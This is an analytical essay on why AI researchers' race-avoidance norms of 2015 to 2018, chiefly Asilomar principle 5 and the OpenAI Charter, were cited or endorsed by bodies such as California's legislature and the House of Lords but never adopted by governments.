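# Why AI researchers' race-avoidance norms of 2015 to 2018 did not bind governments

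## What the researchers asked for and of whom

Between 2015 and 2018, artificial intelligence (AI) researchers published open letters and sets of principles about how people should develop the technology. One of their concerns was racing. If two groups are close to the same breakthrough and the first to reach it gains a great deal, both have a reason to skip safety work. A race-avoidance norm is a stated expectation that developers or governments will not give up safety to be first with more capable AI. The best-known example is one line in the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017. Some public bodies, including California's legislature, later cited or endorsed the principles, but no government accepted them as a limit on its own conduct.

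The three main documents are an open letter of January 2015, the Asilomar principles of 2017, and the charter OpenAI released in April 2018. The 2015 letter contained nothing about racing. In its charter, OpenAI, a leading developer, promised to drop out of a race under certain conditions.

### The Puerto Rico letter, January 2015

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies, held a conference in San Juan in the first days of 2015. FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven members of the organising committee, including the three founders of the AI company DeepMind, Google's director of research, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook. The organisers kept journalists out and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission. One session discussed how legislators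 should improve the law on autonomous systems.

The Future of Life Institute announced its open letter on 11 January in Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge research centre on existential risk, put the first signatories at over 70. They recommended "expanded research aimed at ensuring that increasingly capable AI systems are robust and beneficial". The full text, in the institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), names no addressee, but a reader can infer that it was meant for other researchers and their funders. The prominent signatories it lists are mostly professors, company founders and heads of corporate laboratories, and none gives a ministry or legislature as an affiliation.

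Signing *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) was easy, and nearly 7,000 people had done so by the time *AI Magazine*, the journal of the field's main American association, printed it among its letters to the editor that winter. The count has since reached 11,251.

The letter came with a longer research agenda, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) asked how to judge the merits of a policy on AI. Their candidate criteria included "verifiability of compliance, enforceability" and "adoptability". They also asked whether states could practically enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. So the people at the centre of this effort knew in January 2015 what a rule needs if it is to hold, but they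 listed these points as research questions and proposed no rule.

The letter's request for research succeeded quickly and needed no government action. On 15 January, Elon Musk announced a $10 million donation for research grants that FLI would administer, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns against autonomous weapons.

### The Asilomar AI Principles, January 2017

FLI's second conference met at Asilomar, California, from 5 to 8 January 2017. Conn's *Beneficial AI 2017* (2017) lists speakers from DeepMind, Google, Facebook, IBM, Apple, Baidu and OpenAI, alongside economists, lawyers and philosophers. The last morning's agenda included how to update international treaties. Two people from public bodies sat on the policy panel, one from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, and one from a United Nations crime and justice institute. Slate Star Codex's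 *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), written by an attendee, describes the participants as mostly Americans and Europeans, some with good connections in their own governments. During discussions of arms races, the participants realised that they had no comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian AI researchers.

Three of the resulting 23 principles bear on racing. The wording, from the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), repays slow reading.

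Principle 5, titled "Race Avoidance", reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Its subject is "teams", meaning laboratories or groups inside companies. A state can own, fund or regulate a team, but in ordinary English a state is not a team. The principle also sets no limit on speed. Two teams could work as fast as they could to beat each other and still follow it, provided that they kept to common safety standards.

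Principle 18, "AI Arms Race", is: "An arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided." Here the sentence has no agent at all. Since states buy most weapons, states are presumably the ones who should do the avoiding, but the drafters left that to the reader. The subject is also narrower than the title suggests, because it covers one class of weapon and leaves out military AI in general. (Many of the same people had already asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons in a Future of Life Institute letter of 2015.)

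Under Principle 23, "Common Good", developers should build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) only to further moral aims that most people share, and "for the benefit of all humanity rather than one state or organization". This is the only place in the 23 principles where "state" means a country. But the clause is about who should benefit, so a government convinced that its own lead is good for the world could sign it without changing its plans.

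Policy-makers appear only in principle 3, which says there should be "constructive and healthy exchange" between them and researchers. All three principles on racing also use the mild verb "should". "Must" appears only in the principles on privacy, catastrophic risk and self-improving systems.

FLI's own commentary supports the narrow reading of principle 5. Conn (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, treated the principle as a matter for companies and research teams under commercial pressure, and quoted Musk as saying that firms that don't race get crushed. One of the academics she interviewed, the philosopher Susan Schneider, mentioned countries as parties with a stake in secrecy. The rest of the discussion was about researchers' culture, corporate selfishness and the commercial value of trust.

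The Asilomar principles now have 5,720 signatures, up from 3,542 at an earlier count. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI* on Kris Yotam's wiki divides the total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. The well-known signatories it lists include Musk, Stephen Hawking and Kees Verhoeven, a Dutch politician whose signature did not commit the Netherlands to anything.

### How the drafting shaped the text

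The organisers described their method in the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). Before the conference, they gathered existing reports on the opportunities and dangers of AI, compiled a long list of views about how to manage it, and condensed the list by looking for overlap. They then surveyed the attendees and revised the list heavily. At Asilomar, small breakout groups worked through the draft, adding some principles, rewording others and writing competing versions of several. The organisers measured support for every version in a final survey and kept only those that at least 90% of participants supported.

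A threshold that high makes it hard to pass a precise principle. Suppose that 100 people are voting on principle 5 and all of them accept the bare sentence. Six object to adding that outside inspectors will check compliance, and six others object to naming the safety standard that teams must meet. The principle would pass with either addition alone, at 94%, but fail with both, at 88%. Each detail that would help an outsider tell whether a team had broken the rule loses a few votes, and the losses add up, so a drafter who wants the principle to pass leaves such details out.

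Principle 19 advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, and two signatories later interpreted it differently. Dan Weld of the University of Washington agreed with it as a scientist but was bothered because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was close, an idea he considered a distraction. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took it as a reason to assume that AI will become maximally capable and to prepare for that.

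The vote was probably not the main reason the principles were so generic. According to Slate Star Codex, most were already "generic platitudes" when attendees discussed them over lunch, where some people rolled their eyes and others nearly came to blows. The search for overlap among existing reports had removed much of the disputed material before anyone voted. That suited the organisers' stated purpose, which was to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision. Ninety per cent agreement was good evidence of one, but it was much less useful as an instruction to people who had not attended.

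### The OpenAI Charter, April 2018

OpenAI, then a nonprofit research company, released its Charter on 9 April 2018, according to Timelines Wiki. The Charter contains the most specific race-avoidance promise of the period. OpenAI worried that late-stage work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", could become a race with no time for precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

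Unlike principle 5, this pledge binds the party that wrote it, specifies an action, and gives a rough test for when that action is due. But it leaves OpenAI to decide for itself whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, and to settle the terms case by case. In the Charter's section on technical leadership, OpenAI also insisted that it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence. It was therefore pledging to keep competing until a suitable rival was close to building AGI. One developer made this promise to another, and governments had no part in it.

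Nine days later, Jack Clark, OpenAI's strategy and communications director, enclosed the Charter with his evidence to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2018) argued that norms agreed among researchers, companies and officials could become "templates for law", and that government should help define such norms as well as "adopting them itself in its own practices". Of the OpenAI and FLI documents discussed here, this comes closest to asking a state to change its own behaviour. But the norms Clark described were mostly about misuse, bias and reliability. He offered the Charter as an example of how private companies might publicly bind themselves, and his specific requests on norms were for more dialogue and a workshop. He also opened by telling the subcommittee that success in his three areas would keep the United States "globally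 competitive" in AI, which fits poorly with the Charter's aim of avoiding a race.

In 2018 OpenAI addressed its pledge to stop competing to a rival laboratory. Its later statements have a different audience. In *Our principles*, a list of the company's principles, chief executive Altman (2026) does not repeat the pledge, though he expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments, international agencies and other developers on safety problems before going further. In September 2026 he asked the UN Security Council for global standards (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards.

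### Norms, soft law and expert communities

A norm is an expectation, shared within a group, about how its members should behave. It can exist unwritten, and writing it down does not make anyone share it. Soft law consists of written norms that carry no legal obligation or penalty, such as codes of conduct, declarations and guidelines. The Asilomar principles are soft law. When Conn asked the computer scientist Susan Craw about principle 5, Craw could see no way to police it "except, I suppose, by people accepting the principle". The same is broadly true of most soft law, though some of it works because people care about their reputations or because legislators later copy it into statutes.

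Political scientists describe how experts can influence governments without holding office through an "epistemic community", a network of recognised experts who share a policy aim and beliefs about causes, and whose knowledge officials rely on. The AI researchers of 2015 to 2018 were recognised experts, but it is less clear whether they shared beliefs about causes, given that Weld and Yampolskiy differed over a single sentence. According to Slate Star Codex, the conference created a general impression of agreement on the value of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed".

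### Four steps of uptake

A government can do several things with a norm short of obeying it, so the claim that governments ignored the principles is too crude to test. "Uptake" here means how far a government goes toward obeying a norm, divided into four steps. The examples are invented.

1. Cited: a science ministry reprints principle 5 in a discussion paper, in a box headed "Further reading".
2. Endorsed: a parliament passes a resolution supporting all 23 principles. Nobody's duties change.
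3. Adopted: a defence ministry orders its own laboratories to finish a fixed set of safety tests before deploying any AI system, even if a rival state is about to deploy first. The next minister can cancel the order.
4. Bound: two states ratify a treaty under which neither may deploy such a system until a joint panel has tested it, and either can take a breach to an international court.

The large gap is between the second step, endorsement, and the third, adoption. A government gives up almost nothing by endorsing a norm, but adopting it will require a sacrifice when a rival is ahead. A government that passes a safety law for companies may appear to have taken the fourth step, but it hasn't, because the law may leave its own armed forces and intelligence agencies as free as before.

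### Four explanations

There are four possible explanations for why no government got past the second step with the race-avoidance norms. One is that no government helped write or signed the texts, so none had made a promise it could be held to. Another is low political salience, meaning that AI racing got little attention from voters, legislators and leaders compared with other issues, so politicians had nothing to gain by acting on it or to lose by ignoring it. A third is that there was no penalty for breaking an agreement and no verification, meaning a way for one party to check whether another is keeping it. (Computer scientists, including Russell and his co-drafters in 2015, also use "verification" to mean proving that software meets its specification.) The fourth is that governments understood the request but saw more to gain from competing.

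All four explanations could be true together, and the documents alone are not enough to tell which ones are. They do establish that the authors and signatories were private individuals and one company, as the first explanation assumes. It is harder to say whether this mattered, because governments sometimes adopt norms they did not help write.

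## What governments did with the principles between 2015 and 2018

The documents that show how governments responded to the researchers came from five public bodies: the White House, an ethics panel that advises the European Commission, a House of Lords committee, the British government and the California legislature. Only the California legislature formally supported the Asilomar principles, and its resolution was not binding.

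### The White House report, October 2016

The Obama administration published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* on 12 October 2016, according to Engadget's *The White House reveals proposals to research and fund AI* (2016). The report came out 21 months after the Puerto Rico letter and three months before the Asilomar conference, so it provides a baseline for how officials in Washington viewed the researchers' worries before the principles existed.

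In a 2016 report, White House officials described the fear that AI might improve itself until people could no longer control it, and concluded that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". One reason they gave was that private-sector experts agreed that AI as capable as a person was at least decades away. The other was that the government should do almost the same things whether or not the fears were justified: deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities. *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on long-term AI safety, reprints the report's main passages on advanced AI.

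The second reason works well for research funding but poorly for racing. A government that took the danger seriously would want to start talking to rival governments early, since arms agreements can take years, while one that thought the danger imaginary would have no reason to talk to them. The two governments' policies look the same only if one leaves out those that need another country's cooperation.

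The White House received some similar advice. Stephen Smith, responding for AAAI, the association whose magazine had printed the 2015 letter, wrote that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence and that false perceptions of threat should not curtail research. The dangerous "arms race" he warned of was between trading algorithms in financial markets.

Still, the 2015 letter had asked for research, and the officials recommended paying for some. MIRI called the result "very promising".

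### The European Group on Ethics, March 2018

On 9 March 2018 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, the Commission's 15-member ethics panel, adopted its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and ‘Autonomous’ Systems*. The group described FLI's work, which had culminated in the Asilomar principles, as "one of the leading initiatives" for responsible AI. It noted that most of the signatories were scientists, AI researchers and people from industry.

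The panel then proposed nine principles of its own: human dignity; autonomy; responsibility; justice, equity and solidarity; democracy; the rule of law and accountability; security and safety; data protection and privacy; and sustainability. None is about racing. The closest is a demand, under safety, that developers test systems strictly before release. A laboratory rushing to release a system might well break that rule, but the panel didn't give that risk as a reason for it.

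The panel members observed that a leading position in AI research was "among the prominent goals of superpowers", and they warned of "ethics shopping", in which AI work moves to regions with lower ethical standards. This is much like competing laboratories cutting corners, but it happens between jurisdictions. They proposed a common international framework, with the European Union taking the lead. According to a disclaimer at the front, the Commission had not adopted any of this as its position.

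### The House of Lords and the British government, April to June 2018

A select committee of the UK House of Lords went further on racing than any of the other bodies, apparently without drawing on the Asilomar text. While preparing its report *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018, its members visited the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where researchers warned them of an "AI arms race" in which countries might disregard safety and ethics. The committee concluded that it was "very much in the UK's interest" to steer AI in a more cooperative direction. It recommended that the government convene a summit in London by the end of 2019, open to all interested nations, companies, academics and civil society, to develop a common framework for the ethical development and deployment of AI.

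The committee thought Britain should do this because nobody else would. It described the US administration as relatively uninterested in AI and cautious about international leadership, and it saw few signs that China wished to limit its own intrusive uses of the technology, although the Chinese government had written to the committee hoping for closer cooperation with Britain on AI. The view had wide support within the committee, whose chair, Lord Clement-Jones, told the House in November that the members had achieved "such a high degree of unanimity" over nine months (Hansard, 2018).

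In its chapter on ethics, the committee surveyed the codes and initiatives of IBM, DeepMind, the engineers' association IEEE and several others, but did not include the Asilomar principles. It also suggested five principles for a British AI code, none of which addressed racing. They covered the common good, intelligibility and fairness, data rights, education, and a ban on giving AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. The committee treated racing as a subject for diplomacy and kept the code for companies and public organisations. This is arguably a better division than the one in the Asilomar list, which relied mainly on a rule for "teams".

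The UK Government's reply, *AI in the UK* (2018), was published on 28 June. It reprinted the summit recommendation in full and answered it, together with a related one, in two paragraphs. The first said the government was taking steps "to ensure the UK is a global leader on artificial intelligence" and named three new public bodies that would help. The second described the Sector Deal, a package of up to £0.95 billion to support the British AI industry. Neither paragraph mentioned the summit, so the government did not accept or refuse the proposal. The committee had already called vague statements about Britain "leading" in AI "unrealistic and unhelpful".

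Ministers did have some interest in international work. In January 2018 the prime minister, Theresa May, had told the World Economic Forum in Davos that she wanted to establish rules and standards for using AI responsibly, and that a new British ethics centre would work on them with international partners. But when parliament proposed a summit that year, specifying a city and a date, the government let the proposal drop without giving a reason. Britain eventually hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, almost four years after the committee's deadline.

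### California's resolutions, 2018 and 2023

Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215 on 5 April 2018. The California Legislature's official history of the measure, *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), lists 73 sponsors from both parties. The Assembly adopted the resolution on 25 June, and the Senate did so on 30 August by 39 votes to none, with one senator not voting. The Secretary of State filed it on 7 September.

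In ACR 215, the California legislature declared its support for the 23 principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for related public policy. The 23 included principle 5, on race avoidance, so the resolution endorsed race avoidance in the state where Google, Facebook and OpenAI have their headquarters. But a concurrent resolution is only a statement by the two chambers, and ACR 215 did not require any agency or company to act. Concurrent resolutions do not need the governor's signature, as Local News Matters' *California legislature adopts AI-drafted resolution on regulating, leveraging AI use* (2023) noted of a later one.

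In the Future of Life Institute's announcement, *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), Kiley said he expected his measure to help "reinforce California's competitive edge in the field of artificial intelligence" while assuring that the benefits were widespread. Principle 5 is meant to discourage racing but sets no limit on speed, so seeking a competitive edge did not conflict with it. In the same announcement, Jessica Cussins, FLI's policy lead, called for new norms to "counteract dangerous race dynamics". She and Kiley could both welcome the resolution because its wording was compatible with both their aims.

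Five years later Assemblyman Hoover introduced a near copy, ACR 96. The Assembly adopted it by 74 votes to none on 14 August 2023 and sent it to the Senate, which referred it to its Judiciary Committee on 23 August, the last action on it. The official history, the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), records no Senate vote and lists the measure as "Failed". Also on 23 August, the Secretary of State filed a different resolution that both chambers had passed, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), which backed the Biden administration's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights".

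An analysis of ACR 96 gives some idea of how lawmakers understood the principles. In *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), the analyst for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described them as a way to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, and suggested using them in decisions about facial recognition, licence plate readers and social media algorithms. The analyst reprinted principles 5 and 18 but did not otherwise discuss racing. No organisation registered support for or opposition to the measure.

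### Where each response falls on the four steps

The table lists support for the principles separately from concern about racing, because a body could show one without the other.

| Response | Asilomar principles as a whole | Race avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| White House report, October 2016 | Too early to count | No step in the passages on advanced AI |
| European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, March 2018 | Cited | No step |
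| House of Lords committee, April 2018 | Absent from its survey of ethics initiatives | Endorsed in its own words |
| UK Government reply, June 2018 | No step in its answer on the summit | No step; no answer on the summit |
| California Legislature, ACR 215, August 2018 | Endorsed | Endorsed as one of 23 principles |
| California Legislature, ACR 96, August 2023 | Endorsed by one chamber | Endorsed by one chamber as one of 23 principles |

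None of these responses reached the third step, adoption. The two endorsements from 2018 came from a parliamentary committee and a state legislature, neither of which controls an army or conducts foreign policy.

### How often principle documents mentioned racing

Clarke (2019) provides a wider sample than these five bodies. In *Principles for AI*, he collected 22 sets of principles and scored each against a master list of 50 that he had compiled from a larger collection. A document earned a point for each principle on the list that it reflected "at least modestly". The Asilomar principles scored 11, the same as a set of guidelines from Japan's communications ministry. The European Parliament's recommendations on robotics scored 16, and the Lords committee's principles scored 5.

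Those totals show how broad a document is but not which subjects it covers. Clarke also reprinted the principles, so their wording can be searched for particular themes. Fourteen of the sets date from 2016 to June 2018, excluding Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. In the count below, a document counts toward a theme if its title or its principles, as Clarke printed them, contain the theme's word or a close equivalent. "Interpretability" and "intelligibility" count as transparency, and "bias", "discrimination" and "justice" count as fairness. "Race" counts only when it means a competition.

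| Theme | Governmental documents (3) | Other documents (11) | All (14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Privacy | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Fairness | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Racing | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The two documents that mention racing are the Asilomar principles and a list from UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. The federation's item, headed "Ban AI Arms Race", is about autonomous weapons, so Asilomar principle 5 is the only statement in the set about developers cutting corners on safety to get ahead.

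The zero in the governmental column is weak evidence on its own. If the two race-related documents were picked at random from the 14, neither would be governmental about 60% of the time. A comparison with the researchers' own professional bodies is more informative. The Association for Computing Machinery, the IEEE and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence all issued principles in 2017, and none mentioned racing. A civil servant who read widely in the experts' documents would therefore have seen privacy and transparency repeatedly, but race avoidance perhaps once.

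The count has weaknesses because Clarke's collection is not a random sample and leaves out the OpenAI Charter, which contains a good deal about racing. He also reprinted some documents from other people's summaries. A list of principles can also omit its authors' worries. The Lords committee's principles score zero on racing here, although its report contains a warning about an arms race and a proposal for dealing with it.

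### Whether "failure" is the right word

There is a good case that the principles did not fail, because they contained no instructions to governments on racing. FLI wrote them for people who build AI, and principle 5 applies to "teams". The institute also acknowledged in its California announcement that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

The ethical content also spread, sometimes word for word. Principle 14 reads, "AI technologies should benefit and empower as many people as possible." UNI Global Union printed the same sentence in its own list eleven months later, followed by a close paraphrase of principle 15. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, published principles in October 2017 that share several distinctive phrases with Asilomar principles 9 and 10, including "responsibility and opportunity".

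There is less evidence that the principles spread to governments. Public bodies wrote about transparency, privacy and human values, but they had done so before Asilomar. The White House's 2016 report ended with a call for AI systems to be "open, transparent, and understandable" and consistent with human values, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). FLI's first draft drew on existing reports, so some of the overlap may come from shared sources, or from ideas that passed from officials to researchers.

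FLI also cared what governments did. After the California vote, Cussins said that FLI "encourages other governmental bodies to support the 23 principles". She asked for support but did not ask any government to restrain itself. By that standard, California gave FLI what it wanted, and "failure" is too harsh a word for the principles as a whole.

Public bodies wrote freely about the ethics of AI but mostly left out racing, and the European panel did so even while remarking on the rivalry between superpowers. The British government's reply did not mention the summit. Ministers may have thought the idea unimportant, unworkable or bad for British industry, and the reply is consistent with all three. In California, no legislator in either chamber voted against race avoidance, although a general dislike of the idea among governments would probably have produced some opposition. Legislators may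 have agreed with it, or they may have seen no reason to oppose a sentence that required nothing of them.

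## Explanation one: no government took part in writing or signing them

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it. No state consented to the Asilomar principles, so they created no legal duty for any state. This is enough to explain why no government reached the fourth step of uptake. It doesn't explain why none reached the third, because a government can adopt a policy for its own laboratories without signing anything.

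This explanation also assumes that officials defend texts they helped to write. A diplomat who spends a year negotiating a document has to clear each clause with the defence and trade ministries, learns the reason for every awkward phrase, and looks foolish if the government then ignores the result. By the end, people in several ministries want the document to succeed. A text written outside government has no such defenders, and an official who likes it must start from scratch in getting the ministries to approve it.

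Officials might also have made principle 5 clearer. Someone from a defence ministry would probably have asked whether a military laboratory counts as a "team". The drafters would then have had to answer, or the official would have pressed them to drop the sentence. The second possibility is a problem for this explanation, because officials can make their governments more likely to adopt a text simply by weakening it until it contains nothing they would object to.

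### Who was at Asilomar in 2017

IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, put the number of participants at 150. The caption to the group photograph Conn published and a list of people missing from the photograph together give 156 names and one question mark. That count is still incomplete because it omits Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who gave a talk.

The programme is more useful because it gives affiliations for the 51 people it lists as speakers or panellists at the main conference. The table sorts them by their first listed affiliation and by the country where that employer is based, which is not always the person's own country.

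| Employer | United States | United Kingdom | Elsewhere | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University or research centre | 13 | 6 | 2 | 21 |
| Company | 11 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Nonprofit or professional body | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Government or UN body | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| None listed | | | | 3 |

Baidu is the only Chinese employer, and there is no Russian one. The two people from public bodies were Jason Matheny of IARPA and Irakli Beridze of the UN crime and justice institute. Angela Kane, the UN's senior disarmament official until 2015, is in the photograph but not on the programme. The seven members of the scientific organising committee came from universities, Microsoft, Google and IBM. The sponsors were Elon Musk, two other wealthy individuals, a philanthropic organisation and a university research centre.

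It is slightly too strong to say that no government took part, because Matheny was a serving US official and the organisers surveyed all the attendees on the final wording. But he and Beridze had at most two votes among roughly 150, and it took more than 15 dissenters to reject a principle. There is no sign that either was negotiating for anyone. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Asilomar Beneficial AI 2017 Conference* (2017) credits the principles to "AI leaders and scholars". The Future of Life Institute's list of signatories has no category for states.

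### The German scientists' critique

In 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists publicly protested against the danger of nuclear armament. The Federation of German Scientists traces its foundation to that protest, and in June 2018 eight of its members published a long critique of the Asilomar principles. Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence*, called the principles "an excellent starting point" for discussion but thought them unfit to set or enforce limits. (They also gave the attendance as almost 1,000, perhaps by confusing participants with signatories.)

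Principle 3 asks for a healthy exchange between researchers and policy-makers, as though the two were equals. Bartosch and colleagues objected that in a democracy, the legislature and the executive are not on the same level as groups of scientists or companies. They argued that democratic institutions should set the objectives and that states should be able to punish violations, together with other states when the matter crosses borders. They doubted that researchers could control AI through voluntary agreements that bypassed those institutions.

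Blue and Hogan (2024) made a related complaint in *Getting democracy wrong*. They traced the format, an invitation-only meeting that produces principles, to the biologists' 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering. They argued that this format leaves the public and regulators to react to what experts have already settled. The criticism of the principles' legitimacy is fair, but it doesn't explain why governments ignored the part about racing. Governments often act on the advice of unelected experts, as the US National Institutes of Health did in 1976 when it turned the biologists' containment principles into guidelines for research funding.

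Bartosch and colleagues' objection to principles 4 and 5 explains more. Principle 4 asks for a culture of cooperation, trust and transparency among developers, and principle 5 asks teams to cooperate on safety. The group wrote that cooperation in such general terms is realistic only "on a personal level". Few institutions pay researchers to work together in a spirit of trust, and the rest reward cooperation only when it serves their own aims. If cooperation conflicts with profit or national security, researchers who stick to the principle must be ready to lose their jobs or status, or to go to prison.

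Secrecy laws make prison a plausible risk. An engineer in a military laboratory who warned a foreign rival about a safety flaw could be committing a crime. A state that has not accepted the norm can therefore punish people for following it, even if they signed it.

Events in spring 2018 suggest that Bartosch and colleagues underrated researchers' power over companies. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) describes how 3,000 Google employees signed a letter that April against Project Maven, the company's contract with the US Defense Department. In June Google said it would not renew the contract. AI specialists were scarce and expensive, so Google had good reason to keep them happy, but a government that loses one contractor can look for another.

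The German group's recommendations followed from its view that states must make the rules. It wanted:

- a legally binding precautionary principle for new technology, so that authorities act on a serious risk before anyone can prove its size;
- compulsory risk assessment, with no market launch until a system has passed an adequate safety assessment;
- written national and international rules, including bans or moratoria where necessary, and state and multilateral bodies able to impose sanctions;
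- public money for research on the consequences of AI, and committees of experts and civil society to help spot effects early.

The group urged governments to start at once, since international law with real enforcement takes decades to build. It also wanted to reverse the Asilomar voting rule. It argued that, under a precautionary approach, developing or using the technology should need 90% approval, instead of a principle restraining it.

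These proposals would have given governments a central role, but not all of them would apply to a race between states. A safety assessment at market launch, for instance, would miss a military programme, which has no such launch. Bartosch and colleagues also conceded that even if a ban on AI with general, human-like learning ability were enforceable, someone might ignore it to gain an advantage. Involving governments in the drafting would not remove that temptation.

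### Whether researchers could reach governments anyway

The researchers may not have needed officials at Asilomar, because they could talk to them elsewhere. Belfield worked at the Cambridge existential-risk centre, whose three founders all spoke at the 2017 conference, and he thought the researchers' access to officials was good. He based this on five conditions that, according to the political scientist Mai'a Cross, make an epistemic community more likely to persuade governments. He found all five broadly favourable to AI researchers' activism in general, which included work on ethics, safety and autonomous weapons. The last column of the table applies these conditions to race avoidance alone.

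| Cross's condition | Belfield on AI activism in general | Race avoidance, 2015 to 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The issue is uncertain and politically salient | Met: complex, new and recently salient | Uncertain; its salience is a separate question |
| The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them | Met: access to top corporate and political figures | Met in part: good in Western capitals, poor in Beijing and Moscow |
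| The policy field is coherent: respected numbers exist, the issue involves technical systems, and the experts' goals fit existing institutional norms | Met: for example, data on bias and error rates | Mostly unmet: no comparable numbers on corner-cutting, and governments wanted to lead |
| The experts act early, or while the matter is still technical | Met: they helped set the terms of debate in 2015 | Early, but rivalry between states is not a technical matter |
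| The experts are credible, and more united and certain than their competitors | Met in some respects | Credible, but few other expert bodies mentioned racing |

Belfield had solid evidence that AI researchers and campaigners had access to policymakers. They had contributed to more than 30 national and international AI strategies, and the European Commission had appointed a group of 52 experts from academia, civil society and industry to advise it. The House of Lords committee heard from Cambridge researchers about racing, and a US House subcommittee heard about it from Jack Clark of OpenAI.

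However, neither body could decide whether its country raced. That choice belongs to heads of government and the ministries that run defence and industry. It also belongs to at least two countries at once, which is the main way race avoidance differs from the other things AI researchers wanted. A single government can require companies to test their products for bias, whatever its rivals do, but it can't end a race alone. An expert who is welcome in Washington but knows nobody in Beijing has good access for promoting bias testing, but perhaps half the access needed to help end a race. The participants at Asilomar had noticed this gap.

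Belfield's judgement therefore holds for Western governments, and for them it counts against the explanation. British and American officials could hear about racing without attending the conference, so lack of contact can't be why they held back.

A defender of this explanation could answer that listening to researchers is not the same as helping to write the norms. The Commission's group of 52 supports this reply, because its members were mostly outsiders but the Commission had asked for the text. Belfield reported strong signs from Margrethe Vestager, a senior commissioner, that future EU regulation would build on it. A text that officials had commissioned did better than one they had not requested. But the group's subject was trustworthy AI, which a single jurisdiction can regulate. Official sponsorship may have helped with rules for companies, but the AI Act that the EU passed in 2024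 exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it left governments' own military programmes alone.

Researchers' access to governments has improved a great deal since 2018. In September 2026, Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had all been at Asilomar in 2017, briefed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio asked for a common way to define and report AI incidents. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The briefing doesn't show how good researchers' access was in 2018, but if governments still don't restrain themselves, it will be hard to blame a lack of access.

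### The second Asilomar principles, April 2026

A second set of Asilomar principles offers a rough comparison, because more people from government took part. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, a Californian research centre that studies the spread of nuclear and other weapons, held a two-day conference at the same site on AI in nuclear and biological security. The centre's *CNS Organizes Iconic Asilomar Conference on AI and WMD* (2026) reports over 100 participants, including representatives of "multiple foreign ministries", the US national laboratories and leading AI companies. According to the centre's programme, *Silicon, Swords, and Ploughshares* (2026), an official from the Swiss foreign ministry co-led the discussion group on governance, and the director of the UN's disarmament research institute gave the opening address. Several other speakers had held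 senior posts in the US government.

The organisers published seven principles on 18 June. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) uses "must" in the heading of every principle, whereas the three 2017 principles on racing used only "should". Some of the text is plainly addressed to states. Principle 2 would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under human control and allow new nuclear command systems only if they are shown to reduce the risk of nuclear use. Principle 3 calls for commitments that reduce the danger of AI-enabled escalation. None of the seven calls on governments to avoid a race for more capable AI, so the principles are a test of how officials treat such texts in general, not of the race-avoidance norm.

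The conference secretariat, rather than the officials, adopted the text, "on the basis of deliberations" among the participants. In one respect this is weaker backing than the 2017 principles had, because the people present voted on those. A foreign ministry that sent someone to Asilomar in April 2026 did not agree to anything in the text by doing so.

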